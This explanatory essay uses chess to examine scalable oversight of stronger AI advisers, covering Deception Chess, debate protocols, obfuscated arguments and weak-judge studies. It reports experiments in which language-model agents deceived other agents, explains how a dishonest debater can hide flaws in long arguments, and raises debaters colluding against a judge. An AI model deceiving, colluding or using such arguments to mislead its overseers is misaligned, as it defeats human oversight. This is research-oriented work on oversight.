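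A whole game may contain only a few important lies, so Richard Willis, who had followed the games, wrote two shorter tests. Each had a single position and two imaginary AIs that recommended different moves. In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) invited people with an international rating below about 1500 to read the arguments and decide which AI to trust.

In the first test, readers could not ask questions. Black could exchange queens or move the queen to c5. The honest AI recommended c5, which was the stronger move, though exchanging queens also left Black better off. Five people made a choice or at least stated a preference.

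| Volunteer's strength, as reported | Choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2100, United States scale | Exchange queens (wrong) | It looked natural, and the case against it seemed weak |
| 1900, Chess.com | Exchange queens (wrong) | It damaged White's pawns and kept Black solid |
| About 1450, Chess.com | Exchange queens (wrong) | The honest AI's long line was impossible to check |
| About 1400, Chess.com | Queen to c5 (right) | The other AI left out some of White's replies |
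| Not stated | Queen to c5 (right) | The other move looked like one a human would choose |

The strongest volunteer chose wrongly, but this is less surprising because the difference between the moves was small. The last volunteer guessed that Willis had used an engine to find a move better than the obvious one. This was a clever way to solve the puzzle, but it relied on knowledge of puzzle makers, which would not help anyone judge a real adviser.

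The volunteer rated 1450 first leaned towards the honest AI, but lost confidence when it failed to mention a strong bishop move that the volunteer had found and an engine later confirmed. They then spent so long examining the honest AI's argument that they were too tired to examine the other one as closely, which is partly why the honest AI lost.

In the second test, readers could question both AIs, and Willis wrote the answers. White had an advantage worth about two pawns if the player found the right move. The honest AI recommended advancing the h-pawn one square, and the liar recommended advancing it two. The same volunteer asked both AIs about several lines and bluffed that they distrusted both and were choosing between two other moves. The volunteer ended up 75 per cent confident in the liar and advanced the pawn two squares, which left White with a disadvantage worth about two pawns.

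The liar's case depended on a sequence in which Black captures a pawn and White wins a rook for a minor piece (a knight or a bishop). The volunteer could see that White came out ahead in material and accepted the argument. But the resulting position favoured Black, for reasons the volunteer still didn't understand after following an engine for 12 plies. All of the volunteer's questions had been about a different reply for Black, so they never asked the honest AI about the capture. It had mentioned the same sequence when answering the bluff, and had warned that Black would be slightly better despite losing material.

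Asking questions had made the volunteer more confident without exposing the mistake. Before seeing the answer, they thought more time could raise their confidence to about 85 per cent. Afterwards, they said they had been far too confident and would have needed at least two more questions for the honest AI. Willis agreed that a question about the disputed capture would have revealed the disagreement, but was less sure it would have shown the volunteer whom to believe.

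### How long it takes to know whom to trust

Alex judged moves, but a player could instead try to identify the honest adviser and then follow that person's advice. Suppose one of three advisers is honest and always gives good moves, while the two liars always give bad ones. If the player judges moves correctly 60 per cent of the time, they will approve of 60 per cent of the honest adviser's moves and 40 per cent of each liar's.

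Each time the player approves of an adviser's move, the odds that this adviser is honest are multiplied by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 2, so after n favourable judgements in a row they are

Odds of honesty = ½ × 1.5ⁿ

To be 95 per cent confident, the player needs odds of 19 to 1. This takes nine favourable judgements in a row, after which the odds are 19.2 to 1.

Now suppose that the liars give good moves 80 per cent of the time. The player approves of a liar's move with probability

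0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

Each favourable judgement now multiplies the odds by only 0.6/0.56, or about 1.07. The player needs 53 in a row, which is more than most games allow. If the liars give a bad move only three times in 40, the player needs 144.

Even these figures are optimistic, because a player who is right 60 per cent of the time will approve of nine of an honest adviser's moves in a row only about once in a hundred attempts. Each unfavourable judgement cancels a favourable one, so in the first case the player needs nine more favourable judgements than unfavourable ones. At the rate expected for an honest adviser, that takes 45 judgements, 27 favourable and 18 unfavourable. The last column below allows for mixed judgements in the same way.

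| Player's accuracy | Share of liars' moves that are good | Favourable judgements needed in a row | Judgements needed with a typical mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 9 | 45 |
| 60% | 80% | 53 | About 1,100 |
| 80% | 0% | 3 | About 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 23 | About 100 |

A player who judges all three advisers' suggestions on every move can roughly halve the numbers in the last column, because evidence against one adviser is evidence for the others. This works only when the advisers disagree, since judging a move that all three suggest gives no information about which of them is honest.

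The calculation also assumes that the player's mistakes are random, but a skilled liar would look for bad moves that the player is likely to approve of. If the player approves of those moves as often as good ones, each judgement leaves the odds unchanged, so no number of judgements will reveal the liar. The volunteer who chose the wrong pawn move was in roughly this position, since the liar's argument relied on an obvious material gain and a disadvantage that was hard to see.

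Judging the moves is often a better strategy than picking an adviser at random. Suppose that at a critical moment the honest adviser recommends the right move and both liars recommend the same wrong one. A player who picks an adviser at random will be right a third of the time, so one who can choose the right move 60 per cent of the time does better. But if the game has three such moments, that player will get all three right only 22 per cent of the time. With an accuracy of 90 per cent, this rises to 73 per cent. Willis thought that a chess game usually has only a few critical positions and that a deceptive AI should save its lies for them. If it does, the player gets little practice at spotting lies before one decides the game.

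### What the games can show

Alex's win is some evidence that the advice helped. Based on the ratings, Alex's expected score without advice was only about 0.09. If the advice raised Alex's chance of winning to one half, it made a win more than five times as likely. But this comparison depends on a rough estimate of Komodo's strength, and Aphyer said Komodo played much worse than expected. Max's loss is weaker evidence in the other direction, because a newcomer would probably have lost without advice too.

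Two games cannot show how often people detect liars or how quickly their judgement gets worse as the skill gap grows. The players differed in experience and in their difficulties with the clock, among other things, and neither played comparison games with honest advisers or with none. The advisers were club players who made mistakes a superhuman adviser would avoid, such as Aphyer's misreading of the queen move, which probably made their lies less effective. Willis's participants were volunteers who reported their own strength and read arguments that one person had written for both sides. These trials do show that a player can benefit from advice while trusting a liar, and that someone can question two advisers carefully and become confident in the wrong one.

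A study in which no adviser lied suggests that distrust also does harm. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* asked tournament players to evaluate positions from past games, then let them change their answers after hearing from a stronger or weaker player. Good advice raised the share of correct answers from 41.2 to 50.8 per cent among the stronger participants and from 32.9 to 42.5 per cent among the weaker ones. Both groups gained 9.6 percentage points, but if they had followed the advice whenever it was likely to help, the stronger participants would have gained 22 points and the weaker ones 30. The weaker players therefore lost more by ignoring good advice. A warning that some advisers are lying might well make people ignore even more good advice.

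Zane planned to collect more data with single positions. In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, Zane asked for positions with one clearly best move, preferably one that decided the game, which the advisers could nearly always find but the weaker player had no chance of finding alone. Zane wanted most of the positions to depend on long-term strategy, because a short forced win is often easy to check. Using single positions would also prevent players from judging advisers by how their earlier suggestions had turned out. In a comment on *Deception Chess*, its organiser says that the project never got beyond two games.

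Another LessWrong contributor, Muireall, proposed first measuring how well a person can choose between advisers when nobody is lying. The person would play a series of games with help from one engine at a time, starting with one near their own strength and moving on to stronger ones. They would then get advice from two engines of different strengths without knowing which was stronger. In one version they would see only each engine's preferred move and its evaluation. In another they could look at lines of play up to a certain depth, and in the last they could use the engines however they liked, including having them play each other.

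If the person can tell the engines apart, their results should approach those they get with the better engine alone. Muireall wanted to know whether it is easier to choose between engines rated 1800 and 2100 or between engines rated 2700 and 3300, but had no particular plans to test this. People might only be guessing beyond some limit, or might even prefer the weaker engine because its moves were closer to their own. Muireall expected a single move to provide little evidence of skill. If a game consisted of 30 equally important and independent decisions, the evidence about skill would grow 30 times over a game, while the random variation would grow by the square root of 30, or about 5.5. One move would then separate two players only about a fifth as clearly as a whole game does. In real chess a few moves matter much more than the rest, so most suggestions would provide almost no evidence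 and an occasional one would provide a lot.

There is some evidence that people can choose well between advisers far above their own level if the advisers are not hostile. *Playing Chess With the Devil*, an essay from about 2015 by the computer scientists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan, discusses tournaments in which people could consult several engines during a game. Even fairly weak players who chose between engines that disagreed got better results than the engines did alone. Engines have improved greatly since then, so this may no longer be true.

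Lipton and Regan use a puzzle to explain how a weak player could correct a strong program. Alice has a program that plays perfectly except in one position, and every game ends in a win or a loss. She can let the program play against itself after each legal move. If its recommended move leads to a loss and another move leads to a win, Alice plays the other move. With 30 legal moves and games that last another 80 plies, one decision takes about 2,400 program moves, but Alice never has to judge a position herself. The method relies on the program making the same mistake whether or not Alice is checking. A hostile adviser could deliberately play badly in the tests, and Zane's rules did not allow such tests.

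A reader of *Deception Chess* suggested that language models with access to engines of different strengths could now play all five roles, making it practical to run hundreds of games. Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this. The closest experiments use other games. *The Point of No Return* (2026) includes a maze in which a guide who can see everything recommends a direction to an explorer who can see only the nearby squares. The explorer can challenge the recommendation or let it pass, and the researchers count the advice as deceptive if it is not on a shortest path. The paper mainly studies the point at which a model's reasoning commits it to deceiving, so the maze does not measure how well a weaker player can choose between honest and lying guides.

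*Four Bridges* (2026) tested groups of four language-model agents in which only one knew which room was deadly. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 6 per cent of runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and in every run with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. At least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room in 94 per cent of all runs. The rate was nearly the same when the informed agent was honest, unless it openly disclosed the danger. Some models tried to steer the others away without saying why, but this did not lower the rate. An honest chess adviser who gives safe-looking advice and keeps the real reasons private, as Zane considered doing, might have the same difficulty. The comparison is loose, however, because the uninformed agents lacked information, not skill.

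## Having AIs argue before a weaker judge

The liars in *Deception Chess* could say anything that sounded plausible. Aphyer talked Alex out of a queen move with what Aphyer later called "random unfalsifiable worries", and no rule required anyone to support a worry with moves on the board. Debate adds such rules. Two equally strong AIs argue before a weaker judge, and only the one the judge prefers earns a reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly.

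### One line instead of the whole tree

A chess debate can consist entirely of moves. Suppose one AI, the claimant, says that White wins by taking a pawn with the queen, the losing move in the small tree examined earlier. The other AI, the challenger, plays the reply that it thinks refutes the claim, which traps the queen. Whatever White move the claimant plays next, the challenger takes the queen. A beginner who knows what a queen is worth can see that the claim has failed. If the claimant instead says that offering the knight wins, it delivers checkmate whether or not the challenger takes the knight.

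An adviser working alone chooses the moves for both sides. In a debate, the debater who disputes the claim chooses Black's replies, so the judge learns much more from a single line. The judge follows perhaps 80 plies, chosen by two strong players, from a game tree too large for anyone to search.

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with the game of Go. If AlphaZero shows us a move, we cannot judge it unless we are about as strong as AlphaZero. But we can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for a countermove, then ask the first for its reply, and continue until the game ends. Even a novice can then see which side has the higher score.

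The two AIs must be about equally strong. A claimant rated 400 points above the challenger would average about 0.91 points per game from a level position, according to the rating formula, so it could "prove" many false claims. Irving and colleagues suggest avoiding this by having the same model play both sides.

"AI safety via debate" also proposes debate for arguments in ordinary language. In one example, two AIs discuss where someone should go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped as soon as they felt sure might have chosen Bali after the second statement or Alaska after the third. The debate should therefore continue until one AI has no reply left that it expects to change the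 judge's mind. An AI also loses if it abandons its own answer and switches to Hawaii.

Neither AI has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show where this holds.

### What the theorem covers

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for optimism. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, then returns yes or no. The claimant wants a yes and the challenger wants a no. The claimant can force a yes exactly when

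∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", so in chess the formula describes a forced win for White. A judge who hears more statements can settle a wider class of questions.

| Statements before the verdict | Complexity class | A chess question of this form |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | Is Black's king in check? |
| One | NP | Does White have a move that gives mate at once? |
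| Two | Σ₂P | Does White have a move after which no Black reply takes White's queen? |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | PSPACE | Can White force mate before the move limit? |

The theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer if both sides play optimally. A judge who hears from only one AI can solve only problems in NP.

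A short debate can settle a long piece of work, such as counting the primes below a million. The claimant states the total and how many of those primes lie below half a million. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the challenger says which. The claimant then splits that half in two, and after about 20 rounds the two sides are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

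Each part of the theorem rests on an assumption. Optimal play requires debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always refute a false claim. Real systems can only approximate this, and Irving and colleagues concede that their hope for honest behaviour near the optimum is far from a solid argument. The judge must also apply H without mistakes. In chess, H is the rulebook, which a beginner can apply, but nobody can choose how a person will weigh an argument in words. Finally, the two debaters must compete, because a pair that shared the reward could leave each other's lies unchallenged.

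*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as debates about who wins or how best to play. Irving and colleagues list Go with a limited number of turns among the games that the theorem covers. Whether it covers chess on large boards depends on the drawing rule. It covers the version in which the game is drawn after a long stretch without progress. It would cover the version with no limit on length only if PSPACE and EXPTIME were the same class, which few researchers believe. It cannot cover the version that forbids repeated positions, because EXPSPACE is provably larger than PSPACE.

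Like the other results for large boards, the theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary board, but the fifty-move rule still guarantees that a debate there will end. Only a pawn move or a capture restarts the fifty-move count. A game can have at most 96 pawn moves and 30 captures, so it can't last longer than about 6,350 moves.

### When the argument stops too early

Debaters with 20 plies to use will often reach a position in which neither side has won anything. The judge must then decide who has the better position, which is the skill the judge lacks. One volunteer in *AI debate* accepted a line because it ended with White ahead in material, although the final position favoured Black.

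Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question is too hard to settle. Suppose the limit is 100 moves and one side says that the game will take longer. The two sides then play, with one trying to win quickly and the other trying to hold out. If the game is still going after 100 moves, the judge accepts that the question remains open. This protects the judge from a confident wrong answer, but the debates become useless if too many end undecided. The judge would notice this, but might not notice if a debater won by claiming to know an answer when it should have admitted ignorance.

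When the debaters cannot reach a clear result, they tend to fall back on general principles, as the advisers did with the newcomer Max. One points to the exposed king and the other to the weak pawns, and both may be telling the truth. Someone has to weigh these factors against each other, but a debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest having one debater summarize all the evidence and letting the other challenge any item. They say this works perfectly when the items combine by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure whether it works in other cases. Chess factors often don't simply add up, since an open file, for example, is worth little to a player with no rook to put on it.

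Experimenters can at least detect when a debate was too short to settle anything. They can ask for the judge's opinion after every statement and check whether the judge is still switching sides with each new one at the end.

In the discussion of the Deception Chess games, one reader objected that chess might be a poor test because debaters with enough time could simply play out the game. This is a problem for the experiment more than for debate, since Irving and colleagues want chess debaters to play out the disputed line. But the judge would then need to know only the rules of chess, and the experiment would reveal little about whether people can follow an argument. With a time limit, the judge has to use judgement again. Playing out the game is also weaker evidence about the position when the players are imperfect, because the side with a lost position sometimes wins.

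### Flaws that neither side can find

A more serious difficulty appeared in tests with human judges and human debaters, which Barnes and Christiano describe in their 2020 report *Debate update*. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and changed the meaning of earlier statements, so Barnes and Christiano tightened the rules. One rule for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy can't tailor its answers to the current argument because it has no information about which part the debate has moved on to.

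They also changed the scoring of probabilities. Suppose the honest estimate for a claim is 98 per cent and a liar says 99.99 per cent. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the liar wins 98 times in 100. A scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes removes this advantage.

None of these changes solved what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can construct a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can find, even though both know the conclusion is false. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

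Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, and therefore has none. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false, but can't say which without making progress on finding the factors.

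A chess debate can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that one of the 900 lines left to check in White's three-move plan from earlier refutes the plan. Both AIs have seen enough similar sacrifices to be confident that this one fails, but neither can find the refutation. If the challenger picks Black's two replies at random, it wins one debate in 900, and in the other 899 the judge sees no refutation of the false claim that the plan works.

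The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because a sound plan may also need 900 lines. A dishonest challenger can claim that the sound plan must have a flaw somewhere, without finding one. In both debates, one AI claims the plan is safe, the other claims it isn't, and every line they examine turns out well for White, so the debates look the same to the judge.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably learn to reject the argument about RSA-2048, because everyone knows the factors are hard to find. But they worry that such arguments are easy to construct on ordinary subjects. The dishonest debater looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then repeats this many times. With ten such claims for a wrong answer, about five will be false, and neither debater has to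 know which. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for all the physics questions they had been studying, including one about an iceberg.

The theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the bad line. With limited debaters, Barnes and Christiano argue, the judge can trust only what the debaters can verify with their own resources. In complexity theory terms, the class of questions that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly the class of questions with a written proof that a judge can check quickly with the help of random choices. They also note that experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident in far more answers than they could prove to a layperson step by step. A grandmaster who says that a sacrifice looks unsound often relies on experience of similar positions, which is hard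 to break into steps for a beginner.

### Asking the challenger for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* tries to repair the method by no longer requiring the challenger to find the flaw. In place of a claimant and a challenger, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have a prover, which breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator, which only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

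1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer. The prover earns a small reward to the extent that the estimator agrees.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, about right or too high. It also lists a few subclaims that would settle the matter.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The rules compare the estimator's earlier probability with what its new ones imply. If they disagree in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains and the estimator loses the same amount. If they disagree in the other direction, the prover loses.
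5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the steps from 2 onwards repeat with larger rewards.
6. When the claims have become small enough, the human judge decides one of them directly, and this verdict replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose the estimator gives White's plan a 90 per cent chance of working and the prover says this is too high. If the probabilities for the subclaims then imply only 60 per cent, the prover gains, on average, 0.3 times the weight for that round.

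The advantage appears when nobody can find the flaw. Suppose Black has 30 replies to the sacrifice and exactly one refutes it, but neither AI knows which. In an ordinary debate, the challenger has to pick a reply and is wrong 29 times out of 30. The estimator can instead give each reply a 1 in 30 chance of being the refutation and say that the plan as a whole fails. If the prover picks a reply and says the estimator was too pessimistic about it, the prover gains 1/30 in 29 cases out of 30 and loses 29/30 in the other, for an average gain of zero. The prover therefore no longer benefits from a flaw that neither AI can find.

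Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this protocol. Against any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and that stops the prover from gaining by dishonesty, on average. An honest prover can also win against any estimator, but only if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong,

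P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means the conclusion can hold despite a few mistakes. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority requires discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4.

A forced win in chess is much more fragile, because White needs an answer to every reply. If Black has 30 replies and the plan has a chance ε of failing against each, it may fail overall with a probability as high as 30ε, so ρ is 30. The proof guarantees the honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the prover breaks a claim down. For a plan in which Black replies twice, this is 1/30³, or 1 in 27,000, and the estimator's errors must be even smaller for the reward to be meaningful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their method takes less work than checking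 the complete argument when ρ is far smaller than the number of subclaims, but here the two are equal.

The theorem also covers fewer problems than the original one. It requires both "yes" and "no" answers to have proofs checkable in polynomial time, and wins on large chessboards probably have no such proofs in general. Under the protocol, the estimator wins when an argument is unstable, even if the argument is correct. A beginner who relied on the protocol would avoid unsound sacrifices but also reject many sound ones.

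Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version's main theorem. The assumption that the prover can answer its own subclaims is still hard to meet in the cases that worried Barnes and Christiano, where an expert is right for reasons that no chain of simple claims captures.

### Experiments with weaker judges

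The first test of debate used images of handwritten digits and no human judges. Irving and colleagues trained a small network to recognise a digit from six random pixels, which it did correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. Two programs that could see the whole image then each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and one of them always lied. With the network as judge, the honest program won on 88.9 per cent of the images. The figure fell to 74.4 per cent when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, so making an adviser commit to a claim helped the judge a great deal. However, the liar's task was unusually hard because it could not misreport a pixel.

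Researchers next tested debate on questions about written passages. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in early trials with human debaters and judges. A later study found that debate helped when skilled humans argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

Kenton and colleagues then used language models in every role. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension, and had weaker models judge arguments by Gemini Pro 1.5. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for one answer. When the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task.

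Doing better than a consultant who must lie half the time is a weak standard, because such a consultant is a bad source of advice. Judges who saw a debate did clearly better than judges who answered without help only when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. On the other tasks, debate had a small advantage or none. Judges in those tasks had the same information as the debaters but less skill, like a beginner at a chessboard.

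When the AIs could choose which answer to defend, judges believed a lone consultant about as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. With debate, judges accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. The models are old now, and Kenton and colleagues did not train any debaters on the judges' verdicts, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

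In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly oversight fails as the skill gap grows, also using only models. They call the overseer the Guard and the system trying to get past it the Houdini. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. The researchers gave each model an Elo rating for each role, based on many pairings, and used the usual Elo formula to calculate the Guard's chance of success from the two ratings.

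Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' replies. In debates about questions designed to test truthfulness, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges. On one of the other three question sets, neither rating changed much with ability.

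The best-known figure from this work is a 51.7 per cent success rate for debate at a gap of 400 points. It comes from a model of nested oversight, in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, and so on up to the system that people want to control. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Three steps with a 90 per cent chance each, for example, give 73 per cent. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for a chain whose ends are 400 points apart in general ability, and 51.7 per cent is the predicted chance that all the steps succeed.

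The 51.7 per cent success rate for debate is not necessarily one that any judge in the study achieved. It also doesn't apply to a 400-point gap in chess ratings, because chatbot ratings and chess ratings come from different groups of players. A judge who chooses between two sides by tossing a coin wins half the debates, which may help explain why debate did so much better than the other three games in the study, where success rates were between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent. All four rates fall further for stronger systems. If the debaters' rating does not change with ability, a single debate is better than a chain of several, because extra steps only add chances to fail.

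Engels and colleagues assumed the two debaters would oppose each other. They acknowledge that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

### Judges who expect the AI to be right

Models do not necessarily make the same mistakes as people. People are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Someone who asks a strong engine for a move will probably expect the move to be good, and may give more weight to arguments for it.

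In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple forms of oversight with human evaluators who knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people recruited online answered difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75 per cent of them. Half of the participants first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both possible answers. All participants could then talk to the model freely before deciding.

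Reading both sides made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the arguments raise accuracy from 20 to 35 per cent on the quarter of questions that the AI gets wrong, and lower it from 90 to 85 per cent on the rest. The gain of 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 points is cancelled by the loss of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 points. A judge who always agreed with the AI would be right 75 per cent of the time, and any method of oversight should have to beat that. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid disaster might still prefer the arguments, because they raise accuracy when the AI is wrong.

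In the second study, people checked long answers from GPT-4 by doing research online, and one group also received guidance from GPT-4 on what to look for. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong. The guidance gave no overall advantage.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier, more hopeful experiment in which people with an AI assistant did better than people alone or the AI alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the AI were significantly less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well overall by relying on their own knowledge where they had it and following the AI on everything else. That strategy stops working once the AI has all the knowledge the person has, as when a beginner uses a chess engine.

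Nobody replied to the opposing argument in these studies, so they weren't full debates, but they show that a person can hear the case against an answer and still give it too little weight. Irving and colleagues had anticipated this problem and suggested choosing better judges, training them or taking a majority vote among several. A vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes, and beginners may well all reject the same sound knight sacrifice.

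### One critic instead of a debate

A simpler method stops after the first objection. One AI proposes an answer, another looks for a flaw in it, and the judge decides. This is the two-statement row in the earlier table, so in theory it can settle fewer questions than a long debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested both methods on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of it said whether it agreed, and both could then argue further. A weaker model, acting as judge, labelled the solution correct or incorrect. Developers could use such labels as rewards in training, so their accuracy matters.

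Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a version in which the proposer argued alone. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone, stronger model and judge | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
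| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is useful for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

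The gap in problem-solving skill does not explain where debate helped, because the first two pairings in the table have almost the same gap but only one benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked the solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, treating the criticism as testimony to summarise. This explanation is a plausible hypothesis based on only five pairings, and stronger models may have benefited for other reasons.

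Removing the later exchanges made no measurable difference to the judges. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, which takes less work to produce than a full debate. Replies might still be useful in training, because a critic that never has to answer back might learn to make convincing but false objections. Elasky and colleagues did not test this, because they collected the judges' labels without training a model on them. They also cite earlier work in which AI criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and programs, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

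A single objection works well in chess when one reply refutes the move and the judge can see why. Conor's warning to Max about the rook was this kind of objection, but it did not help because Max never checked it.

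## Checking a plan by its results or by proof

Max could have tested Conor's warning by looking at the board, but few plans are that easy to check. A beginner who wants to follow a plan they can't check needs a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on understanding the moves. That reason may come from the adviser's past results, a proof that the plan works, or a second engine that checks the first.

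### Counting wins

Anyone who knows the rules can count wins. Suppose a beginner wants to find out whether an engine is stronger than an opponent of known strength. If the two are equal and we ignore draws, the engine will score one half on average. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation from that average, is after n games

0.5 / √n

After 100 games, the standard error of the score is 0.05. An engine that has scored 60 per cent is two standard errors above an even score, and a player equal to its opponent would do that well in only about one in 40 such matches. In general, a score of ½ + d takes 1/d² games to be two standard errors above even.

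| Engine's score | Rating gap, by the formula | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 400 |
| 60% | 70 | 100 |
| 75% | 191 | 16 |
| 91% | 400 | About 6 |

A large skill gap makes an engine's moves harder to judge but its results easier to interpret. A beginner can establish in an afternoon that an engine outclasses a club player, but may need hundreds of games to choose between two similar engines. Even 100 games may not be enough if the better player averages 60 per cent, because that player will fall short of the 60 points needed for a clear result in about half of such matches. About 200 games give a four in five chance of one. Draws reduce the number of games needed because they make scores vary less. If half the games are drawn, only 50 are needed instead of the 100 in the table.

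### Predicting the result without the moves

Someone who has seen a chess engine win enough games can predict the result of the next one without being able to predict the engine's moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, an editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

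Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making them. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the more powerful we think a chess program is, the surer we are of the game's result and the less sure we are of the program's next move.

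A prediction about the result of a game can be better than the predictions about the moves that produce it. Arbital's page illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, you say how likely you think Deep Blue is to play each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. If you have no idea which move Deep Blue will play and there are 20 legal moves, each gets 5 per cent. Your predictions about the moves are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

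If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably made a mistake, but if Deep Blue makes that move, it has probably found something better than the move you expected, and your chances are worse than you thought. Likewise, if a beginner knows that the adviser is very strong and wants White to win, the strangeness of the knight sacrifice is no reason to reject it.

This only works if the beginner knows the adviser's goal. A strong adviser who wants White to lose will also make surprising suggestions, and the surprise is then a bad sign. The adviser's strength makes it likely that the game will end as the adviser wants, but doesn't show which result that is. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares Kasparov with a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky would predict the same moves for both, because he can only guess the best move with his own limited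 skill. His belief that Kasparov is the better player helps him predict who will win, but only if he assumes that both players are trying to win.

Vingean uncertainty disappears in very simple games, where people may already know the best play. In Nim, a beginner who has learned the binary rule can identify every winning move, so even a superhuman opponent could not find a better one.

### Winning without a queen

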